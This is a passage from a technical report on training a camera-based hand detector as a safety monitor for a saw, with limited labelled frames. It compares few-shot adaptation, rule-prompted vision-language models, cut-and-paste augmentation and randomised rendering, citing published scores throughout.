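The developer can also store features instead of training a detector. The frozen network processes each labelled hand once, and the monitor keeps the resulting list of features. It then flags any region whose features are close enough to a stored list. The developer can add a new glove with one labelled picture and remove a bad example without retraining. Similar distance measures can also help to reject unfamiliar inputs.

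The last option is to put the example images into a vision-language model's prompt. Gare and colleagues found that this often lowers accuracy. One model with 8 billion parameters scored 11.4 with class names and written instructions, but 7.0 when they added example images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 23.0 to 23.9. In *SynSpill*, a study of spill detection, adding more examples stopped helping after about five to ten.

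Gare and colleagues got better results from the examples by using them to improve the written description. Their program shows the model its misses and false alarms on the training images, prompts it to broaden or narrow the description, and keeps the version that scores best. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to about 26, still well below that of the fine-tuned specialist model.

| Method | What the labels change | Work per frame in use | Main weakness |
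|---|---|---|---|
| Train the last layers | final scoring and box layers | same as before | features cannot adapt to the saw |
| Train everything at a low rate | every weight | same as before | easily overfits and forgets |
| Low-rank adapters | small added matrices | same as before, once merged | rank needs tuning |
| Stored features | a list of examples | feature extraction and comparison | sleeves or lighting can dominate the match |
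| Examples in the prompt | only the prompt | a large model processes several images | far too slow for a blade |

At ten frames per second, the monitor has at most 100 milliseconds to process each frame, and any delay reduces the distance left for stopping. That rules out prompting, and stored features are practical only if the feature network is small. The first three methods don't change the network's speed, so the developer can choose among them by accuracy. Low-rank adapters save little on a small detector, since their main benefit is making very large models practical to train.

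The workshop can compare the remaining two methods using only the frames from its two training sessions. It trains each method on one session, counts misses on the other, and then swaps the sessions. The comparison should also include a ready-made hand detector with no extra training, like the one above the meat-cutting robot. If that detector finds as many hands as the adapted ones, the workshop can keep all its labelled frames for calibration and testing.

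### Scores on images unlike the pretraining data

The best public comparison of few-shot detectors on unfamiliar kinds of images is a yearly challenge at the NTIRE workshop on image restoration. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Qiu, Fu et al., 2025) describes the first round, and *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng et al., 2026) describes the second. Entrants received 1, 5 or 10 labelled objects per class. In the open track they could start from any pretrained model, while in the closed track they could use only COCO images for pretraining. The table gives the mAP, out of 100, of each track's overall winner with 1, 5 and 10 examples per class.

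| Year | Test images | Open track: 1 / 5 / 10 | Closed track: 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | fruit | 66.2 / 64.6 / 62.6 | 36.6 / 47.0 / 51.0 |
| 2025 | parked cars from the air | 60.4 / 58.9 / 59.0 | 23.0 / 29.7 / 28.0 |
| 2025 | car damage | 48.8 / 49.3 / 48.0 | 20.1 / 29.7 / 33.0 |
| 2026 | underwater objects | 57.0 / 57.2 / 58.1 | 23.0 / 29.5 / 31.1 |
| 2026 | parked cars from the air | 59.2 / 59.2 / 59.2 | 41.5 / 46.7 / 51.9 |
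| 2026 | car damage | 45.2 / 46.2 / 48.8 | 21.8 / 34.8 / 36.3 |

In the open track, nine extra examples made little difference. The 2025 winner's score on fruit fell by almost four points. The 2026 winner's three scores on parked cars are identical to two decimal places, so the extra examples probably had no effect on that detector. Most of the ability must have come from pretraining. A model pretrained on millions of images of cars learns little about what a car is from one example, although the organisers acknowledge that such models' pretraining data is hard to trace.

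In the closed track, the examples mattered much more. The 2025 baseline, which builds on stored example features and then fine-tunes them, rose from 6.8 to 24.0 on parked cars and from 10.1 to 30.0 on car damage. For the workshop, the choice of pretrained model may therefore matter more than having 20 labelled frames instead of 10. Extra labels should help most with whatever the pretraining photographs lacked, such as an unusual glove.

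The team that won the open track in 2025 noticed that many objects in the training images had no label, because "ten examples" meant ten labelled objects, not ten fully labelled images. Training penalises the detector for finding unlabelled objects, so the team had it periodically add its own predictions to the labels. With only 20 frames, the workshop can draw a box around every hand, including the second hand at the edge of the picture.

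The 2026 winner found that its detector located most objects but often gave them the wrong class. It added a vision-language model to check the classes, but this check would take too long at a saw. When "hand" is the only class, the corresponding error is that the detector finds a region but scores it too low. Detector A missed the gloved hands in this way.

### How much depends on the examples drawn

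The challenge reports give one score per setting, based on one supplied set of examples, and another set could have given a quite different score. With one example per class, Wang and colleagues scored 39.8 on the set that earlier papers had used, but averaged 25.3 over 30 random sets, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.2. That interval implies a standard deviation of about six points between individual sets, so the score on the usual set was more than two standard deviations above the average. They found that the average stabilised only after about 30 sets.

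More examples reduce the variation but do not remove it. On surface defects, the small detector with 20 examples per class had a standard deviation of 0.026 in mAP over three random sets, too few to estimate the spread well. The order of training images and other random choices also add variation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a spread of 20% to 28% between training runs and treats differences below about one point of mAP on a single collection as ties.

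A small test set is more misleading when a developer reports only the best of several attempts. Suppose a developer trains six detectors that each miss 10% of hands, and tests each on 20 fresh, independent frames containing one hand each. Each detector has a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of finding every hand. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.12)^6, or about 54%, so a developer who reports only the best result is more likely than not to report a perfect score for a detector that misses 10% of hands.

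*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on finding defects with stored features, found that the choice of examples often changed the score as much as the choice of method. It therefore ran the methods on the same ten sets of examples and compared them set by set, so that an easy set raised the scores of both methods being compared.

*Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 training sets, averaged three training runs on each, and reported the mean of the four worst sets as well as the overall mean. The worst sets are important for a safety monitor because the workshop will install one detector, trained on one set, and it may perform worse than the overall mean.

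The workshop can't repeat this properly with two training sessions, because different frames from the same sessions would be too alike to show the full spread. It can still choose its frames well. In *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026), a program that learned to choose complementary medical images outperformed the other selection methods at every set size, and its choices covered a wider range of appearances. The workshop's training frames should therefore be as varied as its test frames.

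### Written rules instead of labelled hazards

A vision-language model can also work without labelled hazards. The developer writes a safety rule, such as "no hand within 20 centimetres of the moving blade", and asks the model whether a picture violates it. This would avoid the shortage of hazard pictures, and the developer could change the rule in a minute.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, tested the idea on hazards such as chemical spills and missing eye protection. Staging these hazards would be dangerous, so they had one model turn written scenarios into structured lists of objects and relations, and another generate 1,207 synthetic images from the lists. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

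Seven models scored between 0 and 0.86 when given only the pictures. Six of them scored at least 0.88 when given the list of objects and relations instead, with the explicit hazard labels removed. The models could evidently identify hazards from a description, but often failed to extract the relevant facts from the picture. At a saw, the relevant fact is the distance between a hand and the blade.

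The two models that performed best using images alone were Gemini models. A Gemini model had also selected which synthetic images to keep, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that it rejected some valid but difficult ones. This selection may have favoured Gemini models.

They then trained three small models on the synthetic images and tested them on real photographs from the web, 13 showing hazards and 8 showing compliant scenes. Before training, each model found 1 of the 13 hazards. Afterwards, two models found 4 and the best found 7, with no false alarms. Training on synthetic images helped, but the best model still missed 6 of the 13 hazards. The 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 19% to 75%, and even the lower end is far above the saw's 1%. With only 8 compliant images, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

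Those models had roughly 2 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger one might do much better. But the photographs were simpler than real laboratory scenes and mostly showed a single violation.

In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 3,006 real stock photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses for their CompliVision dataset. They paired each photograph with five sets of rules taken from regulations, and annotators marked each set as complied with, violated or not applicable. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three answers.

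Without fine-tuning, the main model scored 0.58 on traffic, 0.36 on construction and 0.34 on warehouses. After fine-tuning on about 4,000 labelled pairs of image and rule set in each area, it scored 0.84, 0.84 and 0.75. Labelling only the pairs on which the model was unsure or inconsistent gave similar or better scores with 1,054 to 1,362 human labels per area. That is a large reduction in labelling, although the method was originally supposed to need no labels.

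The average score also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 0.21 to 0.57 in an earlier comparison using the same untrained model. Ng and colleagues had removed clauses with "except" or "unless" to make the rules easier to interpret. A rule for a saw needs such exceptions, because a hand is allowed near the blade when the blade is still.

Rule-prompted models are too slow to stop the blade in time. On a data-centre graphics processor, they took between 0.18 and 12 seconds for each image and rule set, and the most accurate untrained model was the slowest. Even in 0.18 seconds, a slipping hand travels 36 centimetres. These models could still do less urgent jobs at the saw, such as checking that the guard is in place before a cut or picking out recorded frames for a person to label.

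### Typical failures and how to find them

A detector can learn the setting instead of the object. Deng and colleagues added new products to a detector for shop shelves, using ten images of each. When the images came from the same kind of fisheye camera above a shelf, the detector found every item of the new product in an average of 72% of test images, with a range of 32% to 95% across products. With phone photographs instead, the figure was 0%, the same as with no images of the product. The workshop should therefore take its training images with the installed camera, and expect to take new ones if it changes the camera.

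The detector may also learn features specific to an operator. If the only person with blue sleeves appears in half the training frames, the detector can treat a blue sleeve as evidence of a hand. The developer can test for this by leaving one operator out of training and checking whether the detector misses that person's hands more often. Another check is to paint out the hand in a few frames and leave the sleeve. If the confidence hardly drops, the detector was relying on the sleeve and may miss a bare arm. To test for reliance on the background, the developer can compare false alarms on empty frames from the training sessions with those from other days. A large difference means that the detector has memorised what the table looked like.

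Confidence scores also commonly stay high when accuracy drops. In one of Gare and colleagues' collections, a vision-language model labelled 98% of sound fishplates, the metal bars that join railway rails, as defective. Gare and colleagues tried to improve the confidence scores by asking the model a yes-or-no question about each box. Average mAP on the 20 collections rose from 19.4 to 21.6, but the new scores ranked some correct boxes lower, so a developer who relied on mAP alone would have chosen a version that missed substantially more objects.

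A detector's scores on its training frames don't show whether it is overconfident, because after enough passes through 20 frames it can score nearly every hand in them close to 1. The developer has to run it on frames from other sessions, group the boxes by confidence, and count how many in each group contain real hands. If only 70% of the boxes scored above 0.9 contain hands, the detector's confidence is too high. Missed hands have to be counted separately because they have no box, and so no confidence score to check.

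Fine-tuning can also make a detector worse at tasks it could already do. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with three examples per class, AP on the original 15 classes fell from 80.8 to 66.1 when they fine-tuned the whole network, but to 79.1 when they trained only the last layers. Low-rank adapters don't prevent this loss. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the adapter with the best detection score cut the model's accuracy on general questions about images by 35%, and the largest adapter cut it by 56%, which tests of detection alone would not have revealed.

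A saw monitor doesn't need to detect buses or sheep, so forgetting those classes does no harm. Forgetting becomes dangerous if the workshop later fine-tunes the detector on ten pictures of a new kind of glove and recall on bare hands drops. Keeping the old frames in the training set reduces this risk; Wang and colleagues mixed examples of old and new classes in this way. The workshop also has to recalibrate the threshold and repeat the whole test after each round of training, because the earlier 299 trials tested a previous version of the detector.

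## Composing training images by cutting and pasting

Pasting is the easiest way to enlarge a set of 20 training frames. A program cuts the hands out of those frames, pastes them onto pictures of the empty table and labels the new images itself, so nobody has to draw more bounding boxes.

### From a cut-out to a labelled image

For each composite, the program goes through six steps:

1. Segment the object. A mask records which pixels belong to the hand.
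2. Transform the cut-out and its mask. The program resizes and rotates both, and changes the brightness and colour of the cut-out.
3. Choose a place in the background picture.
4. Blend the cut-out into the background.
5. Write the new label. The box is the smallest rectangle around the transformed mask.
6. Correct the old labels. If the cut-out covers part of an object that was already there, that object's box shrinks to the part still in view.

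A segmentation network can draw the masks, but it may make them too large or too small. To test the effect of such errors, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, enlarged and shrank masks before training image classifiers on the composites. Accuracy held steady when the masks were too large and fell quickly when they were too small. For the saw images, it is probably better for a mask to include a thin rim of the old table than to leave out a fingertip.

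The cut-out should also include the forearm up to the point where it leaves the picture, because no real frame shows a hand that ends at the wrist in the middle of the table. The cut end of the arm then has to sit at the edge of the new picture, which limits where the hand can go.

The realistic range of hand sizes is limited too. If the camera hangs 150 cm above the table, a hand raised by 15 cm looks 150/135, or 1.11, times as large as one on the table. Scaling the pasted hands to between about 0.9 and 1.2 times their original size would cover most heights and some of the variation in people's hand sizes.

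In the last step, the developer decides how much of an object must be hidden before its label is deleted. Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, delete a label only when the object is completely hidden. Some other programs also delete it when very little of the object is visible. Deleting the label of a partly visible object is risky for a hazard monitor, because two visible fingertips without a label train the detector to treat fingertips as background. If too little of a hand is visible to label sensibly, the program can leave that region out of the training penalty.

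### Blending

The simplest blend mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the cut-out (the foreground), B is the background and I is the composite. The mask sets α to 1 inside the hand and 0 outside it. With only these two values, the hand has an unnaturally hard edge. Blurring the mask softens the edge by producing values in between. If a glove has brightness 180 and the new table 60, a pixel with α = 0.5 gets 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 = 120. Real photographs have soft edges too, because a pixel on an outline collects light from both sides. The edge pixels of a cut-out therefore already contain some light from the old table, so a hand cut from a pale table keeps a pale rim when pasted onto a dark one.

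Poisson blending copies the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their values. It chooses the pixels inside the pasted region to minimise the sum of

((I_p − I_q) − (F_p − F_q))²

over all neighbouring pixels p and q, while the border of the region keeps the background's values. Suppose a row of the original picture reads 120, 150, 150, 120, where the outer pixels are board and the inner ones glove. On a table of brightness 60, the row becomes 60, 90, 90, 60. The glove is still 30 brighter than its surroundings, and there is no visible edge.

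Poisson blending can also erase the object. If the outline runs just inside the glove, the row is 150, 150, 150, 150, and all the differences are zero. The result is 60, 60, 60, 60, an empty table labelled "hand". Kassel and Werman (2021) saw Poisson blending hide large parts of pasted objects in *DeePaste*. *FLASH* (2026), a method for pasting defects into pictures of defect-free products, therefore uses soft edges for small defects and Poisson blending for larger ones.

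Blending the edges of a pasted object does not correct the rest of the image. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual faults of composites as light from the wrong direction, inconsistent shadows, mismatched colour tones, and possibly the wrong size or perspective.

### Learning the seam instead of the hand

In a set of simple composites, every hand has a seam around it and nothing else does. A detector can therefore do well in training by detecting seams instead of hands. Such a detector will also do well on held-out composites, which have the same seams, but miss hands in real images.

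In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) measured how much this matters. They pasted packaged groceries, such as a cola bottle and a bag of rice, into photographs of indoor scenes. They trained a detector on about 6,000 of these composites and tested it on finding 11 particular products in real photographs of kitchens. Kassel and Werman later repeated the main comparisons and added a method in which an image-filling network redraws a thin strip along the seam. The scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, out of 100.

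| How the objects were pasted | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Soft edges | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| A mixture of blends | 72.4 | |
| Several blends of each composite | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Several blends, plus distractors | 76.2 | |
| Redrawn seam | | 73.7 |
| Several blends, including a redrawn seam | | 77.8 |

The repeat experiment's results were within one point of the original's on every setting used in both. Poisson blending gave the worst results in both experiments. In the original, it reduced average precision for the bag of rice from 57.7 to 20.7.

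Dwibedi and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, they make several versions of each composite that differ only in how the objects are blended into the background. The label stays the same while the seam changes, so no one type of seam helps the detector. Every version still has some seam around each product, so they also paste in distractors, which are other, unlabelled objects with the same kinds of seam. A seam then no longer shows that a product is present. Distractors improved the score for ten of the 11 products but lowered it for the other, a sauce, from 66.2 to 55.6.

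Later work found that blending mattered much less. Ghiasi and colleagues got similar results with and without it, and Nauen and colleagues gained 0.1 percentage points from softening the edges. This is probably because both groups also trained on many untouched photographs, and a detector that relied on seams would have failed on those. The detectors in the table were trained without real photographs of the test kitchens. A workshop with 20 real frames and thousands of composites is closer to that situation, so it should use both parts of the remedy.

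Push sticks, offcuts, pencils and empty gloves would be good distractors for the saw. The developer can also cut out a patch of bare table and paste it into another frame, which produces a seam with no object inside it. If the trained detector fires on such patches in frames it has not seen, it has learned to detect the seam.

### The dispute over placement

Dwibedi and colleagues pasted images of grocery items at random positions, including places where no real box could stand. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether random placement works for general classes, such as "boat" or "person".

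Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, found that it did not. They had 1,464 photographs and trained a separate detector for each of 20 classes. They made each composite by pasting one or two objects of a class into a photograph that contained none, either at random or where a second network selected. They had trained that network to predict what a blanked-out box contained from its surroundings. For the selected positions, they used it to score 200 random boxes in each photograph and pasted only into boxes that scored above 0.8 for the class.

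| Average precision, out of 100 | No pasting | Random place | Recommended place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 classes | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.0 |
| Boat | 47.8 | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Person | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |

To test whether seams were the problem, Dvornik and colleagues enlarged objects slightly and pasted them back in their original positions. The average score across the five classes tested was 51.6, compared with 50.7 without pasting. (Their table prints 48.7 for the score without pasting, but the five class scores average 50.7.) When they removed every real example of the class and trained only on randomly placed ones, the average fell to 33.8. The wrong surroundings were therefore far more harmful than the seams.

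Two years later, Ghiasi and colleagues got the opposite result with random placement. For each composite, they took two of COCO's 118,000 photographs, resized each by a random factor between 0.1 and 2, and pasted some of the objects from one into the other, so a giraffe could appear beside a footballer at any relative size. Box AP rose by an average of 1.3 points across seven versions of their detector. With only a tenth of the photographs, it rose by 4.8 points, or by 6.9 when they used a narrower range of sizes.

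The experiments differ in three ways that could explain this. Even a tenth of COCO is about 11,800 photographs, eight times as many as Dvornik and colleagues had, so Ghiasi and colleagues' detector trained on many more objects in their natural surroundings. Ghiasi and colleagues also pasted objects into full scenes beside real ones, whereas Dvornik and colleagues pasted them into photographs that had no real example of the class. Ghiasi and colleagues trained their network to predict each object's outline as well as its box, which may make it rely more on the object and less on the surroundings.

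Neither paper varied these factors one at a time. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since random pasting helped more when Ghiasi and colleagues used fewer photographs. That trend might still reverse below 11,800 photographs.

Recent work has not settled whether pasted objects need plausible backgrounds, and the tasks differ. Nauen and colleagues, who train classifiers, got better results with varied backgrounds drawn from all classes than with more plausible ones from the object's own class. But they had first cut the original object out of each background and used a network to fill the hole. When they pasted objects over ordinary photographs, which still contained their own objects, accuracy was 31.3%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 81.4% for the full method. Filled backgrounds accounted for 25.7 percentage points of the gap between pasting over ordinary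 photographs and the full method, more varied object sizes for 11.4, and mixing in untouched photographs for 12.5.

A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so a second object in the background is a bigger problem for it than for a detector. The corresponding danger for a detector is an unlabelled real hand in the background. The workshop's empty frames avoid this if somebody checks that they are empty.

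*Depth-Copy-Paste* (Guo, 2025) places people in backgrounds more carefully. The method estimates the distance to every point in the background and looks for a region whose distances match those of the person to be pasted. It also picks backgrounds that resemble the person's original surroundings. With 40% synthetic data, the mAP of one face detector rose from 0.847 to 0.866. At 70% to 80%, gains across the detectors levelled off or reversed. Random pasting also helped, but less. These detectors had a large public collection of real faces to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about sets of 20 frames.

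Placement matters more when the surroundings are part of what the detector should recognise. *Multiclass Semantic Segmentation of Wildland Fire Images* (2026) pastes fire only where the neighbouring pixels have a suitable mix of ash and vegetation, because fire in an impossible place would make the training data less valid.

At the saw, a pasted hand is plausible almost anywhere, because every background shows the same table. A network that recommended places could even do harm, because it would learn from 20 ordinary frames that hands belong near the front edge and would keep putting them there. The monitor must also detect a hand that reaches in from the far side of the blade. The program can roughly imitate this rare case by rotating a cut-out 180 degrees and attaching the arm to the far edge of the picture, although the light will then fall on the wrong side of the hand.

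The workshop can combine this with a more cautious kind of pasting that suits fixed cameras. Kassel and Werman pasted objects into empty scenes at their original positions, which keeps their size, shape and lighting correct. On night videos, a network trained this way to separate moving objects from the background had an F1 of 0.752, compared with 0.585 for the best of three other methods that needed no human labels. Some composites of the saw can keep the hand in its original place under new boards and dust, while others can move it to places where no hand has been photographed.

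### Partly hidden hands

Pasting one object over another creates occlusion with exact labels, because the program controls which pixels are covered. Occlusion had the largest effect of all the variations Dwibedi and colleagues tested. Leaving out overlapping objects lowered their score from 73.7 to 63.1, while leaving out objects cut off by the edge of the picture lowered it by only 1.9 points.

Ling, Huang and Hur (2022), in *Humans need not label more humans*, used the method for crowds in which people block one another from view. They trained on 64,115 ordinary photographs and tested on a two-part collection of images of heavily occluded people. The scores are average precision (AP) for the outlines, out of 100.

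| Training | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| People pasted at random | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| People pasted near others, with varied colour, size and angle | 19.5 | 18.6 |

Random pasting did not make the network worse on ordinary photographs, where AP for people went from 48.7 to 49.2. Pasting near people already in the picture was more efficient than pasting at random. With one to three pasted people per picture, it gave an AP of 19.1 on the first part, compared with 17.9 for random placement.

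Ling and colleagues then tried to make the composites more realistic. Matching the size of the pasted people to the scene lowered AP by 0.6 and 0.3 points on the two parts, and a fixed blend lowered it by 0.2 and 0.6. More accurate masks also lowered it, but they were available for only 15,482 people, compared with 262,465 in the full set. Differences this small could be chance, but they suggest that a developer with limited time should vary the composites before making them more realistic.

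Even the best score in the table is low. A newer network scored 26.7 on the first part without pasting and 28.9 with it, so changing the network raised the score for occluded people more than pasting did.

For the saw, the program can paste cut-out boards over the hands. In their work on shop shelves, Deng and colleagues found that the type of object in front mattered little, as long as it covered the right part of the object behind. A few boards could therefore represent many workpieces, provided they cover the fingers or most of the hand as real workpieces do. Deng and colleagues also report that training was faster and accuracy was better when the bounding box contained only the visible part of an object.

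Cutting and pasting can't reproduce some kinds of occlusion. A pasted board lies entirely over the hand or entirely under it, while a hand that grips a board has its thumb on top and its fingers underneath. Pressing down flattens the palm and creases the glove, but a cut-out of a relaxed hand shows neither. The composite also lacks the narrow dark shadow where the hand touches the wood. With a dusty grey glove on a dusty grey board, that shadow may be one of the few signs that a hand is there.

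The developer can keep some real grips by cutting out the hand and the board as one object. This preserves their contact and the shadow between them, and loses only the shadow on the table. More elaborate methods try to create what is missing. *BOOTPLACE* (2025) uses an image-generating model to redraw the border of pasted objects, which also adds shadows. One of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues adapted inserts 3D models instead of cut-outs. It finds horizontal surfaces to place them on, prevents collisions and estimates the room's lighting.

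### What 20,000 pairings contain

If each of the 20 training frames shows both of the operator's hands, they give 40 cut-outs. With 500 empty frames as backgrounds, there are 40 × 500 = 20,000 pairings, and ten positions for each pairing would give 200,000 images. The backgrounds must not come from the sessions reserved for the threshold and the test, but the workshop can easily record more empty frames on other days.

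All these images still contain only 40 views of hands, which come from two sessions and so from at most two of the three operators. Cutting hands out of all six sessions would include the third operator, but would leave no unseen hands for the test.

Pasting a few labelled examples onto new backgrounds can make them more useful for training. *Control Copy-Paste* (2025), which describes a method for finding objects in aerial images with few labels, reports that three examples placed in forty settings gave results comparable to those from a 20-example set. The variety made the detector less likely to mistake a setting for the object. New backgrounds help less with a fixed camera above a saw, where little changes except the boards, the light and the dust.

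In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector for a camera on a waste bin. They had 86 real training photographs, a set almost as small as the workshop's, and found no gain from adding 695 images made from 100 objects.

| Training images | mAP@0.5, mean of four runs |
|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 0.691 |
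| Plus objects on plain backgrounds | 0.680 |
| Plus objects pasted into new backgrounds | 0.560 |
| Plus the same composites with a pasted hand | 0.594 |
| Plus all the images without pasted hands | 0.487 |

Every real photograph showed an item in somebody's hand, but the first composites showed the item alone. Adding a hand raised the mean by 0.034, but the interval over the four runs went from −0.063 to 0.199. The program had only three different hands to paste. An earlier version had six and seemed to show a reliable gain of 0.088. Behbahani and colleagues then found that two of those hands came from test photographs, so they discarded the result and repeated the experiment.

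With only 31 test photographs, the exact scores are uncertain. The extra objects were also of unknown origin and had not been photographed with the bin's camera, which is another reason for the workshop to use only pictures from the installed camera. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) uses backgrounds from the factory where its detector will work. In *IBURD* (2025), which pastes litter into underwater scenes, detectors did best on test pictures from surroundings like those in their training images.

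Pasting therefore multiplies places, sizes, backgrounds and overlaps, but it adds no new hands, gloves or poses. Dwibedi and colleagues had 600 photographs of each product from different angles, and their score fell from 73.7 to 68.3 when they left out the variation in 3D viewpoint. Rotating a flat cut-out can't replace those photographs, because it never shows another side of the hand. For the conditions that the workshop listed when it set its requirement, the division looks like this:

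| Factor | What pasting can vary | What needs new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand covering | the colour of a photographed glove | another material or shape of glove |
| Light | overall brightness | low sun and shadows across the fingers |
| Dust | dust on the table | dust on the hand |
| Occlusion | boards lying over the hand | grips and contact shadows |
| Pose | position, angle and size | new finger positions and viewpoints |

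Pasting doesn't vary the camera's own effects, such as blur and noise, either. A hand moving at two metres per second travels 2 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so it looks blurred, while a cut-out of a resting hand is sharp. A hand photographed in good light also has less noise than the dim table it is pasted onto. The program can add blur and noise to the cut-out. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (Nikolenko, 2019) describes experiments in which imitating the faults of a specific camera, such as lens distortion and blur, improved results on real pictures. Those experiments were about estimating motion, so the benefit for detecting hands is less certain.

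The real frames also have to make up a substantial share of the training images. But if the program draws half of its training images from the 20 real frames, one pass through 20,000 composites repeats each real frame 1,000 times, and the detector will memorise them. It is more sensible to start with a few hundred composites.

The workshop can test whether composites help in the same way it compares training methods, by training on one of its two training sessions, testing on the other, and then swapping them. It does this with and without composites, using several random seeds, and makes the composites only from hands in the session it is training on. If the composites don't reduce the misses, the workshop should leave them out and photograph more hands.

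## Randomised rendering and generative image editing

A hand pasted from another photograph keeps its original glove, finger positions and lighting. Rendering and generative editing can change all three. Rendering builds a whole scene from 3D models, so the developer can bend the fingers or lower the sun. Generative editing uses an image-generating model to redraw part of a real photograph, for example to put a glove on a bare hand.

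### Scenes drawn at random

A developer needs 3D models of the hands, the blade and the table to render the saw, and must set the light, the surface textures, the camera position and the pose of each hand. Domain randomisation picks these settings at random for each image, from ranges so wide that a real photograph should look like one more variation. The labels are exact because the rendering program computes which pixels belong to the hand.

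*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the quantity to minimise as an average over everything the program can draw. Slightly simplified, it is

E_e E_x [ l(o(x, e), y) ]

x stands for the settings that determine the label, such as the hand's position and pose. The other settings, e, include light, texture and the exact camera position. The program renders x and e as an image o(x, e), and l is the penalty when the network's output differs from the label y. Each E is an average over random draws. Because y does not depend on e, training on this average tends to produce networks whose outputs do not depend on e either.

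Randomised rendering covers only the conditions the developer chose to include. If the program never goes below 100 lux, the detector gets no rendered examples of dimmer light. The developer also has to choose how often rare configurations appear. If a hand reaches in from the far side once in 1,000 cuts, a program that copied real frequencies would show it in about 10 of 10,000 images. The developer can put it in 2,500 instead, but the detector's scores will then reflect the frequencies in the renders, so the threshold has to be set using real frames.

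Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks to locate a given simple solid, such as a cone or cube, on a table. They randomised the simulated scenes by covering every surface with flat colours, gradients or chequered patterns, moving the lights, shifting the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and adding up to ten other objects. On 480 real webcam pictures, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot guided by two of the best networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

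Partial occlusion made little difference for most of the solids, but the average error for the tetrahedron rose from 0.8 to 3.2 cm. The standard deviation was 5.8 cm, so the network must have been far off in some pictures. The networks always returned a position and were not required to detect whether the object was present, so the experiment gives no miss rate.

Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied randomised rendering to detecting cars on real streets. They rendered 100,000 images from 36 car models and about 8,000 textures, adding random shapes near the cars as distractors and unrelated photographs as backgrounds. They compared these images with Virtual KITTI, 2,500 renders that closely imitate the street photographs used in the test. The scores are average precision (AP) out of 100, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

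| Detector | Trained on randomised scenes | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Two of the three detectors did better when trained on the unrealistic images, but there were 40 times as many of those. The test counted only cars that were more than 40 pixels tall and at most slightly cut off by the edge of the picture. Tremblay and colleagues stopped training when the test score levelled off and reported the best results, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

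At high recall, the randomised images gave lower precision than Virtual KITTI. A safety monitor has to work at high recall because it must have few misses. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that their random scenes lacked some real arrangements, such as rows of parked cars.

They then trained the Faster R-CNN detector further on 6,000 real photographs, which raised its AP to 98.5. Training on real photographs alone gave 96.4, so the renders added only about 2 points. The synthetic-to-real gap is the accuracy lost when a model trained on synthetic images is used on real ones. It was about 18 points here, measured against the detector trained on real photographs alone.

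Both groups removed one kind of variation at a time. For the cars, light mattered most. Fixing the light lowered AP from 73.7 to 67.6, leaving out the random textures lowered it to 69.0, and leaving out the distractors lowered it by about one point. For the solids, distractors mattered most, and training without them raised the error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. A developer can't count on either ranking holding at a saw, so it is safer to vary the light, textures and distractors.

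Hands are harder to render than cars or cones because they bend and gloves crease. The workshop may also lack the time to build thousands of good scenes. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* compared several methods with only 200 synthetic training images each. The task was to find car-body parts in real photographs, and the scores are mAP@0.5:0.95.

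| 200 training images | mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|
| Randomised renders | 0.697 |
| Renders chosen for their similarity to real photographs | 0.720–0.726 |
| Half with generated backgrounds, random prompts | 0.731 |
| Half with generated backgrounds, prompts based on real photographs | 0.739 |
| Half repainted in the style of real photographs | 0.658 |

In the two versions with generated backgrounds, the program pasted the rendered parts back on top, so the objects and their labels did not change. Each score comes from a single training run, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which simple selection did at least as well as generation with a few thousand renders.

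### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model trained in one setting can do in another. It applies to models that answer yes or no, such as "hand in the danger zone" or "no hand". Call the renders the source S and the workshop's real frames the target T. For every model h in the family the developer is choosing from,

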